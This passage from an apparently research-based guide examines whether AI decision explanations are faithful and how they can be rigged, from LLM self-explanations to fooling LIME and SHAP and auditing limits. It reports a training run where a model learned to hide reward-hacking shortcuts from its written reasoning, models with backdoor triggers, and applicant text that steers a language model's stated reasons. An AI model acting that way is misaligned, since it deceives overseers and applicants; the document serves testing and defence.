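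The average also doesn't show how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These "highly misleading" instances made up about 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen 3 model had the highest rate, at 15.1%, while GPT-5.2 had 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.4%. These are percentages of pairs of cases, so they don't mean that 7.7% of GPT-5.2's explanations contained a false statement.

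In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

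In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Hidden bias was therefore not the usual cause. The models were apparently worse at describing how they used the most relevant details than at reporting that they used sensitive ones. A lender should still run the swaps for sex and race directly, because even rare hidden bias can amount to unlawful discrimination.

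### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer knows nothing about the model. To check this, the same experiment replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations led to better predictions in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger.

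| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Access to their own written reasoning can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't write any and still had one. But the advantage is small, since the outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what NSG measured was therefore information that a good outside observer could have supplied from the case and the answer.

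An outsider's explanation that predicts the model well may be useful to a refused applicant. But an auditor who wants to know whether the model is reporting on itself will learn more from the comparison with outside explanations than from the NSG figure. Providers should report both the NSG figure and the comparison.

### The case against these tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a decision that changes after a tester inserts text may have changed by chance. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also affect the answer, as can asking for an explanation. Deleting the inputs named in an explanation may not change the decision, because the model can use general knowledge instead. Some models still label a review as positive or negative after the tester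 has removed every opinion word.

Testers can address the first two objections with controls. Suppose 12 of 100 loan decisions change when the tester adds a detail, but 8 change when the tester adds only a comma. Most of the 12 changes may then have nothing to do with the detail. Running each unedited application several times shows how much the decisions vary without any change to the text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* similarly estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given that two models' answers varied. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible NSG was 77.8%, and the actual figure was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounted for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

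If a model gives the same answer without the words its explanation credits, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this, which weakens their objection to deleting inputs. Their objection to artificial text is stronger, because such text can make a model refuse to answer or contain patterns that the model can exploit. Using pairs of real records avoids most of these problems. They set simulatability aside in a footnote, describing it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they offer no separate argument against NSG.

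They also doubt that models can explain themselves faithfully at all, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any record of how it reached that answer. The advantage of self-explanations over outside ones is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but it is only two to four points, so considerable doubt remains.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them, and treating them as arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh. This could work for a doctor, who can check the clinical evidence an explanation cites, but it doesn't work for an applicant refused credit, because a US lender must give the actual reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires some way to test faithfulness.

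### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A language model can also explain its own decision with a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that should produce a different decision. A tester can check the explanation by making that change and asking the model again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested counterfactual explanations written by ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to change its own answer, and then classified the new version. One task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the other was to judge how two sentences relate logically. The study measured faithfulness as the share of edited texts for which the model's answer did change.

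Each doubling in model size was associated with a success rate about 12 percentage points higher, after controlling for the task, the model family and the prompt. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, which matters because a model can easily change its answer by rewriting everything.

When Kalyvas and colleagues prompted the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the models changed fewer words, and more of the changes fell on passages that people had marked as important. But the edits were less likely to change the models' answers. A provider that chose its prompt by asking reviewers which explanations looked best could therefore end up with less faithful explanations.

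Both tasks used short texts with two possible answers, and the models belong to older families, so these results don't show how well a current model would do with a loan application full of numbers. A lender can find out with little effort by having its model write a few hundred counterfactuals and running each one through the model several times. As with counterfactuals from any other method, it should also check that each suggested change is possible and as small as it could be.

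### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. A provider may show this text to a loan officer as the explanation, assuming that the answer follows from it. Cheah and colleagues distinguish two properties that this assumption conflates: whether the text reflects what influenced the decision, and whether the decision depends on the text.

A tester can check the second property by editing the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2023 by deleting parts of the reasoning or inserting mistakes. For example, if a model refuses a loan after writing "this applicant's debts are high", the tester changes "high" to "low" and checks whether the model still refuses. If it always does, that sentence probably didn't affect the decision.

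Passing this test is not enough, because the answer can depend on reasoning that conceals the real influence. For example, an applicant's postcode might lead the model to write "the income looks unstable", which might then lead it to refuse the application. Editing that sentence would change the decision, so the reasoning would pass without mentioning the postcode. The insertion test could detect this if the tester changes the postcode and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Testers can also calculate NSG for visible reasoning, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reached the same broad conclusion when it used the reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

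### Training models to explain themselves better

If a model fails these tests, its developer can try to train it to do better. Cheah and colleagues did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a random word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it had changed the answer and for not mentioning it when it hadn't. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would have earned only half of the rewards.

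Phi-CCT was near zero before training. After training, Llama reached 0.536 on random words and 0.664 on hints, while Qwen reached 0.404 and 0.607. Scores also improved on questions from other datasets. In a simpler kind of training, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. This taught them to detect influence but not to mention it in their explanations.

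Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. The exception was Llama trained on random words, which scored 0.178 on hints. Training on hints had no comparable effect on random words, and Qwen showed no comparable effect in either direction. A provider that trains on insertion tests could therefore get a high Phi-CCT from a model whose explanations still leave out other influences. Testers should use insertions that the training didn't include.

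The gains may also be overstated because Cheah and colleagues decided which insertions were influential by looking at the original model and didn't update those labels as it changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they left the insertion out, which reduces the risk of a false mention but could leave an applicant with less information.

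Google had a much worse result from a different kind of training pressure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high mark from the automatic grader without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

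Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released.

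The crucial difference between the two experiments is what the reward depended on. Cheah and colleagues compared each explanation with a separate measurement of what had changed the answer, so the model lost its reward if its explanation omitted a real influence. In Google's run, the model could keep taking the shortcut and avoid the penalty by not mentioning it in its reasoning.

A provider training a language model to write refusal letters could easily repeat Google's mistake. If reviewers keep rejecting letters that mention an applicant's postcode, and the provider trains the model on their ratings, the model may learn to stop mentioning the postcode while still using it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the provider has trained the model on ratings of its explanations or reasoning. The buyer should also change the postcode in a set of test applications to see whether the decisions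 change.

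## Can an explanation be rigged?

A provider can accidentally train a language model to leave postcode out of its refusal letters. It can also do this deliberately, because it knows that its model discriminates and wants to hide it. The deliberate version is called fairwashing, and Goethals and colleagues point out that it denies people the chance to contest unfair refusals.

A dishonest provider can rig an explanation in many ways because it controls the model, the explanation method and often the data that testers see. An applicant or other outsider usually controls only what goes into the application, but even that can change the reasons a loan officer reads.

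### A model that behaves well only under test

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the application, many of which don't resemble any real person's. Suppose again that the toy lender records home ownership, and that among its real applicants, all homeowners have a stable income and nobody else does. A copy that changes the applicant's income but not their home ownership is then obviously artificial. A dishonest lender could apply a harmless rule to copies like this and a discriminatory rule to real people. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the harmless rule. Real credit files contain many more inputs, so altered copies break more patterns and are easier to recognise.

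Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested how well this works. They imagined a company that must let customers and regulators query its model before those groups approve it. They used three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). In the first two, the discriminatory rule used only race, and the harmless rule used one or two made-up inputs unrelated to race. In German Credit, the discriminatory rule used only gender, and the harmless rule used the size of the repayments relative to income.

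They built separate versions of each system to fool LIME and SHAP, and tested them on the 10% of cases they had held back. These are the results with one harmless input:

| Dataset | LIME explanations that hid the trait | Agreement with the discriminatory rule | SHAP explanations that hid the trait | Agreement with the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
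| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

An explanation "hid the trait" if it ranked something other than race or gender first. The agreement columns show how often the rigged system decided real cases the same way the discriminatory rule alone would have. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a score of −0.42 before the rigging and 0 afterwards, while the made-up input's score rose from 0 to 0.42.

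SHAP was harder to fool. When the harmless rule used two inputs, the system kept race from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the scores over several inputs. When built to fool SHAP, the system also mistook some real cases for artificial ones, so it didn't always discriminate as the provider intended.

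The trick worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed the size of LIME's neighbourhood, its distance measure, or the number of reference profiles for SHAP. Switching methods was more useful, because systems designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A tester should therefore run both and investigate any case where only one names a protected trait.

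### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods by multiplying each input's LIME score by its SHAP score. The researchers repeated the COMPAS experiment with rigged systems that were better or worse at telling real cases from artificial ones. They measured this ability with the F1 score, which is 1 for a system that catches every artificial case and raises no false alarms.

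LIME worked until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.5, but more gradually. The combined method's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. It was therefore better than either method alone, but a provider that can reliably recognise artificial cases could still fool it. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't build a system specifically to fool the combined method, so these results probably overstate how well it would resist a determined provider.

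Multiplying the scores can also hide a disagreement between them. If LIME gives race a score of zero, as it did for the COMPAS defendant above, the product is zero even if SHAP correctly ranks race first. Someone looking for rigging will learn more from the two separate scores, because the disagreement is the warning sign.

### Testing with real cases only

A tester can avoid the problem by using only real cases. The simplest way is to compare the results for pairs of real applicants who are alike in everything relevant except one protected trait, such as gender. The rigged system classifies both as real, so it applies the discriminatory rule to both.

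Slack and colleagues did not try this, but their results suggest how well it would have worked. The system that fooled LIME on COMPAS followed the race rule in every held-back case, so a Black defendant and an otherwise identical white defendant would have received opposite predictions. The system that fooled SHAP departed from the rule in 9% of cases. If it did so at the same rate for matched defendants, at least 82% of pairs would still have received opposite predictions.

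These systems used only race, so they are unusually easy to catch. If a lender's model gives gender only a small weight, most matched applicants will get the same decision, and the tester will need to compare their scores as well. Close matches may also be rare in a small dataset. Changing the gender on a copy of a real application produces a perfect match. This copy is artificial, like LIME's, but it is probably harder to recognise because LIME altered every input at once in these experiments.

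Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, developed an explanation method that needs only past cases and the system's decisions about them. It measures how much learning each input should change someone's guess about the decision:

Guess = F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

G is the starting value before anything is known about the applicant, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the adjustment made when input j is known to be xⱼ. The sum includes only the known inputs. F turns the total into a probability when the system makes yes-or-no decisions. During training, the method hides inputs at random so that it learns to predict from partial information. The input with the largest adjustment becomes the top-ranked reason.

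The researchers tested Rule of Thumb on ten rigged systems of the kind that Slack and colleagues had designed. It ranked the hidden trait first in more than 89% of cases in every system, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP ranked the trait first in at most 5% of cases, with one exception, where they still ranked the decoy first more often.

Rule of Thumb measures what predicts a decision, which may differ from what the model uses. If all the toy lender's homeowners have a stable income, home ownership predicts approval as well as income does, even though the lender's rule doesn't use home ownership. When Rule of Thumb ranks gender first, the model may be using gender or something closely related to it, such as part-time work. The tester then has good reason to investigate but doesn't yet have proof that the model uses gender.

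### Why some tests share the weakness

A tester may also want to check an explanation that a provider has already produced. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called AXE for this. If the explanation gives income as the main reason, AXE finds the past applicants with the most similar incomes, ignores everything else about them, and uses the model's decisions about them to predict its decision about the current applicant. The score is the share of correct predictions across all applicants, and it is higher when the explanations name inputs that predict the model's decisions well.

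The researchers compared AXE with two common measures that alter the inputs. PGI alters the inputs that the explanation calls important, which should change the output a lot. PGU alters the unimportant ones, which should change it very little. For each of ten rigged systems, they wrote some explanations that correctly named the protected trait and others that named a decoy. AXE scored the correct explanations higher for all ten systems. PGI failed to do so for three and PGU for seven.

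In the German credit system rigged against LIME, AXE scored the correct explanations 1.000 and the decoy explanations 0.680. PGI scored the correct ones 0.032 and the decoys 0.148, so it rated the false explanations more than four times as highly. When PGI changes an applicant's gender or the decoy input, it creates the kind of artificial case the system was built to recognise. The system then applies its harmless rule, which uses the decoy instead of gender.

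Any test that changes inputs and measures how the output changes has this weakness. This includes changing applications directly, which works well for finding unintentional mistakes. Planting a known rule doesn't help either, because the fault is in the model, not the explanation method.

AXE earned its perfect record on an easy set of problems, in which one trait decided almost every outcome and the decoys did little to predict it. In a real credit file, postcode or occupation might predict the decisions nearly as well as the protected trait does. True and false explanations would then receive much closer scores.

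### An explanation that matches every decision

In the extreme case the gap disappears. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can reproduce every one of a model's decisions and still mislead. They studied explanations of a whole model, in the form of a simpler set of rules that imitates it. The usual quality measure for these is fidelity:

Fidelity = 1 − L(E, B)

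L(E, B) is the average disagreement between the explanation E and the model B, such as the share of cases in which their outputs differ. The proof needs only two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which always have the same value. People consider x₁ a legitimate basis for a decision and x₂ a forbidden one. The model outputs yes when x₂ is at least 0, but according to the explanation, it outputs yes when x₁ is at least 0. Because the two inputs are always equal, L(E, B) is 0 and fidelity is 100%, even though the explanation names the legitimate input and the model uses the forbidden one.

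Suppose everyone from one ethnic group lives in the same district and nobody else does. A lender refuses people because of their ethnicity but explains that it refuses applications from that district. AXE would give this explanation the same score as the true one, because the people who share an applicant's district are exactly those who share their ethnicity. A tester also couldn't find a matched pair of applicants from that district who differ in ethnicity. The only ways to tell the two explanations apart are to inspect the model or to try an artificial applicant from that ethnic group who lives elsewhere.

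A tester therefore needs real cases to detect a model that behaves differently on artificial ones, and artificial cases to separate inputs that always occur together in real life. If a provider uses both tricks at once, someone may have to inspect the model itself.

Inputs rarely match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani proved a second result for ordinary data. If readers would distrust the model once they knew which inputs it used, a misleading explanation exists whenever:

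L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

Here L(E, B) is the error of the best explanation that is allowed to use any input. The term ε_R is how often the best model without forbidden inputs disagrees with the real model. The term ε_A is the extra error from also keeping forbidden inputs out of the explanation, and ε₊ is the most error that readers will tolerate. If the first three errors are 2%, 3% and 1%, the left side is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9%. Readers who tolerate up to 10% error could then receive a misleading explanation. The more the other inputs reveal about race or gender, the smaller ε_R becomes and the easier it is to mislead readers.

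### The bail experiment

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations would mislead people who knew the subject. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew the bail process in depth and 31 said they were at least somewhat familiar with it. From 37 inputs in a dataset of about 32,000 US defendants, the students marked which ones a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. All the students rejected race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

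The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two inputs the students wanted. They wrote three explanations of it, which matched 97.3% to 98.9% of its decisions. In an online test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

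| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted inputs | Left out | Included | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its actual rules. With 41 students in four groups, the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its rules were probably one student in 11, and one more would have cut the ratio to about five. But a gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be chance, even in groups this small. Leaving race and gender out of the explanation apparently accounts for most of the difference, and the students' reasons for their answers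 support this.

The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning didn't prevent the effect. Letting people ask their own questions may work better. The six remaining students used a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to give a reliable success rate, but a tester can easily copy the idea by asking the provider for separate explanations for each protected group.

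### Choosing the most convenient explanation

A provider can also mislead people without building anything special, by generating several correct explanations and releasing the one that suits it. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to do this: switch to another explanation method, change the method's settings, or rerun a method that has a random element until it gives a convenient answer. The toy lender could keep debt out of its refusal letter by choosing a SHAP reference applicant exactly on the approval line, which changes debt's score from −30 to 0.

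The explanation also depends on which model is explained. When auditors can't query a company's system, they sometimes train an imitation of it and explain that instead. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings by the news organisation The Markup. SHAP ranked "is an Amazon brand" as the most important factor in The Markup's imitation, followed by product reviews. Another imitation with the same accuracy, 69%, gave a different order of importance. A company could therefore publish whichever imitation makes its system look most innocent, or dismiss an auditor's findings as a product of the imitation the auditor chose.

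Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) define cherry-picking in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. The provider has a set of candidate explanations and a rule for ranking them, such as "prefer the fewest changes". An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked candidate under that rule.

The definition is hard to enforce because the provider can choose the rule afterwards. In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the changes that would have led to approval are:

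| Change | Inputs changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000 and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

Under the fewest-changes rule, the lender should report the first explanation, which would reveal that her gender mattered. If the lender instead announces that it uses the smallest distance, a standard choice, that rule selects the second explanation. Nobody who sees only the announced rule and the reported explanation can tell that the lender chose the rule to get that explanation.

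Hinns and colleagues also simulated an audit using a census dataset on incomes. The provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code and could recreate the candidate explanations. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the smallest distance, ten cases were enough to expose it. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, many candidates tied, and the auditor found no violations in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten random cases has about a 43% chance of finding nothing, and would need to check 36 to reduce this to 5%.

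Comparing average quality was much less effective because random variation can hide deliberate selection. The researchers ran the search from many random starting points, with and without the ban on sensitive inputs. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations found with the ban needed fewer changes on average than those found without it.

Hinns and colleagues conclude that preventing cherry-picking is more promising than detecting it later. A tester should ask the provider to commit to a model version, explanation method, settings, ranking rule, tie-breaking rule and random starting point before it generates any explanations. The tester can then rerun the procedure and check that every letter matches. A match doesn't show whether the provider tried other procedures first and chose the most flattering one, so the check works best if the tester or a regulator helps choose the procedure.

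### Altering the scores afterwards

Someone who has no access to the model can still rig the evidence by changing its outputs before an auditor sees them. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, imagine a person who works on the system's logs or reports and makes many small swaps of scores between members of the favoured and disfavoured groups. The overall distribution of scores stays exactly the same, so checking the totals would not reveal the swaps.

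On a diabetes dataset, the original model's rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by 47 percentage points. One version of the swaps reduced this gap to 4 points, and SHAP's score for gender fell to almost zero, but the test set contained only about 104 patients. The results were much weaker on the German credit dataset, where the original gap was only 6 points and five of the six versions widened it.

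Khan and Khan did not test a countermeasure, but the swaps leave an obvious trace because they give some people somebody else's score. A tester who can run the model should rerun a random sample of cases and compare the results with the provider's records. If one record in ten is wrong, checking 29 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. A tester who can't run the model can compare the records with the decisions that real applicants received.

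A provider can also doctor the dataset it gives an auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies several ways of doing this and statistical tests for detecting them. Auditors can make this harder by drawing their own sample from the full decision log instead of accepting one the provider prepared.

### Tampering with the input

An outsider who can't touch the model may still be able to change its explanations through the input. The best-known attacks are the small nudges that Baniecki and Biecek describe, which alter the reasons but not the decision. If x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the model and g the explanation method, then:

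f(x) ≈ f(x′), but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′)

*A View on Vulnerabilites* (Pachl, Langer and colleagues) gives the example of a rigged explanation for a CT scan. The AI still reaches the same diagnosis, but the explanation highlights a different part of the image, and a radiologist who relies on it could take a biopsy from the wrong place. Testing the AI's accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the diagnosis hasn't changed.

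According to Pachl and colleagues, most of these attacks require detailed knowledge of the model and the explanation method, so an insider is a more likely attacker than a patient or an applicant. Credit files also offer fewer opportunities than images. Goethals and colleagues point out that changes to a table of figures are easier to see than slight changes to pixels, and lenders can check whether a stated income is true. But applicants freely choose some inputs, such as the size and length of the loan, so a tester looking for near-identical applications that receive different reasons should start with those.

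Besides averaging several explanation methods, a provider can include manipulated inputs in the model's training to make its explanations more stable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) develops a version of this approach and compares it with earlier ways of stabilising explanations.

The reverse attack changes the decision and keeps the explanation looking normal. Noppel built models with a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor. These models give correct predictions and ordinary explanations until a particular pattern appears in the input, then give the prediction and explanation the attacker chose. Someone must first tamper with the model or its training data, but then the attacker only has to supply the pattern. In a lender's system, the pattern might be an unusual loan amount that leads to approval, while the loan officer's screen lists a stable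 income and low debt as the reasons.

A loan officer who looks for fraud by reading the explanations would miss this. A tester can compare the system's decisions with those of a second model, trained separately on data from a trusted source, and examine the cases where they differ. To measure how well the comparison works, the tester can plant a trigger in a copy of the system and count how many of the affected applications it finds.

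### Text that steers a language model's reasons

Tampering takes much less skill when a language model reads the application, because the attacker only has to write text. An applicant could add a sentence to a cover letter or an uploaded document that tells the model to emphasise a steady career and not mention recent debts. The decision might stay the same while the loan officer reads a more favourable account of the case. The sentence might also change the decision without appearing among the reasons given for it.

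Experiments by Cheah and colleagues give some grounds for concern. Before special training, their two small models were hardly more likely to mention a hint that had changed the answer than one that hadn't. But the hints were openly visible and weren't meant to control the explanation, so the experiments don't show how often a deliberate instruction to control it would succeed.

A lender can measure this on its own system by running each test application in three versions: the original, one with a harmless extra sentence, and one with a steering sentence that tries to influence the reasons. The harmless sentence controls for random variation. Suppose the main reason changes in 12 of 200 applications with the harmless sentence and in 30 with the steering sentence. The difference of 18 suggests that the steering sentence changed the main reason in about 9% of applications. The tester should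 count changed decisions separately and check how many explanations mention the inserted text.

The lender can reduce the risk by first extracting facts such as income and length of employment from the documents, then giving only those facts to the model that makes and explains the decision. If another language model extracts the facts, the applicant's text could steer that model instead. The lender should therefore repeat the test on the complete system and compare the extracted facts with payslips and credit records.

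## What can an outsider verify without opening the model?

Most of the tests so far require running the lender's model on applications chosen by the tester, which outsiders often can't do. A consumer group that collects refusal letters from its members has only each applicant's data, the decision and the explanation. A regulator with a lender's records, or a bank that buys scores from another company, may have many more cases but only the same three items for each. Whether these are enough to expose false explanations depends largely on how many people each explanation covers.

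### Checking a letter against other people's decisions

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a region plus a simple rule. Suppose a letter reads, "We refuse applicants who earn less than €2,000 a month and owe more than €10,000." The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is "refuse". Anchors produces explanations of this kind. LIME's weighted sum also amounts to a rule for a region around the applicant, but LIME doesn't define where that region ends.

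The local loss of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

Here x is the applicant who received the letter, R is the region, g is the rule, f is the model, and x′ is a random applicant. To grade a whole explanation layer, the auditor chooses a limit γ for the local loss. The explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. For example, if γ is 10% and 4% of letters contain rules that fail for at least 10% of the people they cover, the explainability loss is 4%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose this measure because a few terrible explanations can produce the same average loss as many mediocre ones.

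An auditor can check a letter only against other cases in its region, and one or two are not enough. A rule that is wrong for 10% of the people it covers still has a 35% chance of fitting ten random cases perfectly. To find even ten cases in a region that covers a share λ of applicants, the auditor needs about 10/λ cases in total. This number grows quickly as explanations become more specific. Suppose each condition in a letter is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other conditions:

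| Conditions in the letter | Share of applicants in the region | Cases needed to find ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 10,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | about 10 million |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | about 11 billion |

The last figure exceeds the number of people alive. In real credit files, the conditions overlap because people with low incomes often have low savings, so the regions would shrink more slowly.

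An auditor might hope to manage with fewer cases by pooling weak evidence from many letters. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this doesn't work in general. Their proof covers any auditing method and any population in which at least one input, such as income, varies continuously. There is always some model and set of explanations for which the method misjudges the explainability loss at least a third of the time if it has fewer than about this many cases:

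c / (ε × λ^(1 − kε))

Here λ is the share of applicants in the smallest region, ε is the error the auditor will accept, and c and k are constants. When ε is small, halving λ roughly doubles the number of cases. The paper also describes a method that splits the cases into two groups and checks the explanations in one group against the decisions in the other. It succeeds with about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. This kind of audit is therefore practical when the regions are large.

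However, an explanation may be accurate only if it covers a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed data on three nested spheres, with one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either fails for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the latter is less than a billionth of the data. The shape is artificial, and their evidence about methods in actual use comes mainly from images. They accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few inputs, and this may apply to a credit model that groups its data into ten factors.

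A provider can also make auditing easier by using the same regions for many explanations. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of cases an audit needs depends on how many applicants one could pick without any of them falling in another's region. That number is 20 if a lender divides all its applicants into 20 groups and gives each group one rule, which makes the audit fairly easy, but it can be enormous if every letter has its own small region. A buyer should therefore ask the provider to state the region for each explanation and the share of past applicants it covers. SHAP scores come with neither a region nor a rule, so this check doesn't apply to them.

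### What an explanation rules out

Readers tend to use an explanation as a guide to other cases. For example, an applicant who is told they were rejected for low income will expect a higher income to help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies when an explanation gives any basis for such expectations. Its results cover SHAP, which the earlier work did not.

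They start with F, the set of all models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the decision narrows this to F_predict, the models that would give this applicant the same result. Learning the explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the models that would also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of results for other people that the decision alone left open:

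Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

S is a random list of other applicants, and F|S is the set of all results that the models in F could produce for that list. The symbol ⊊ means that the set on the left is part of, but not all of, the set on the right.

Suppose a score depends only on monthly income. An applicant with €2,000 scores 40, and the explanation is that the score rises by 2 points per €100 at that income. If the reader knows that the score follows a straight line, an applicant with €3,000 must score 60. But if the reader knows only that the score stays within half a point of some straight line, the score could have a tiny wiggle at €2,000, and the explanation might describe only the slope of that wiggle. The explanation then rules out nothing about the score at €3,000 or at any other incomes the reader might check.

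Günther and colleagues prove that the common explanation methods have the same problem when the model can be arbitrarily complicated:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score (gradient) | Any smooth function, even one with limited steepness | The steepness is limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
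| Anchor that is right for only some of its region | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the score changes slowly and the letter gives the new score |

Two kinds of explanation are informative for trees of any depth: an anchor that is right for everyone in its region, and a counterfactual that is certain to be the closest. Other kinds remain uninformative even if the provider is honest and an outsider collects any finite number of them, although for anchors that are sometimes wrong, the proof requires regions that don't overlap.

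An explanation can be informative in this sense but nearly useless. A decision tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 end points, each with its own score. Even if the reader knows one applicant's score, the tree could give any combination of scores to 1,023 other applicants. A counterfactual explanation reduces that number to 1,022. Günther and colleagues present their definition as a minimum requirement and leave open how much information people need in practice.

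The negative results have limits too. They concern what a reader can rule out with certainty, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's method reaches conclusions that are probably right. Günther and colleagues leave to future research whether many explanations could support these weaker conclusions. The proofs also assume inputs that vary continuously, but the toy lender has only eight possible applicants, so SHAP scores do rule out some of the rules it might be using. A true counterfactual also remains useful to an applicant who makes exactly the change it describes.

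### Asking for a guarantee

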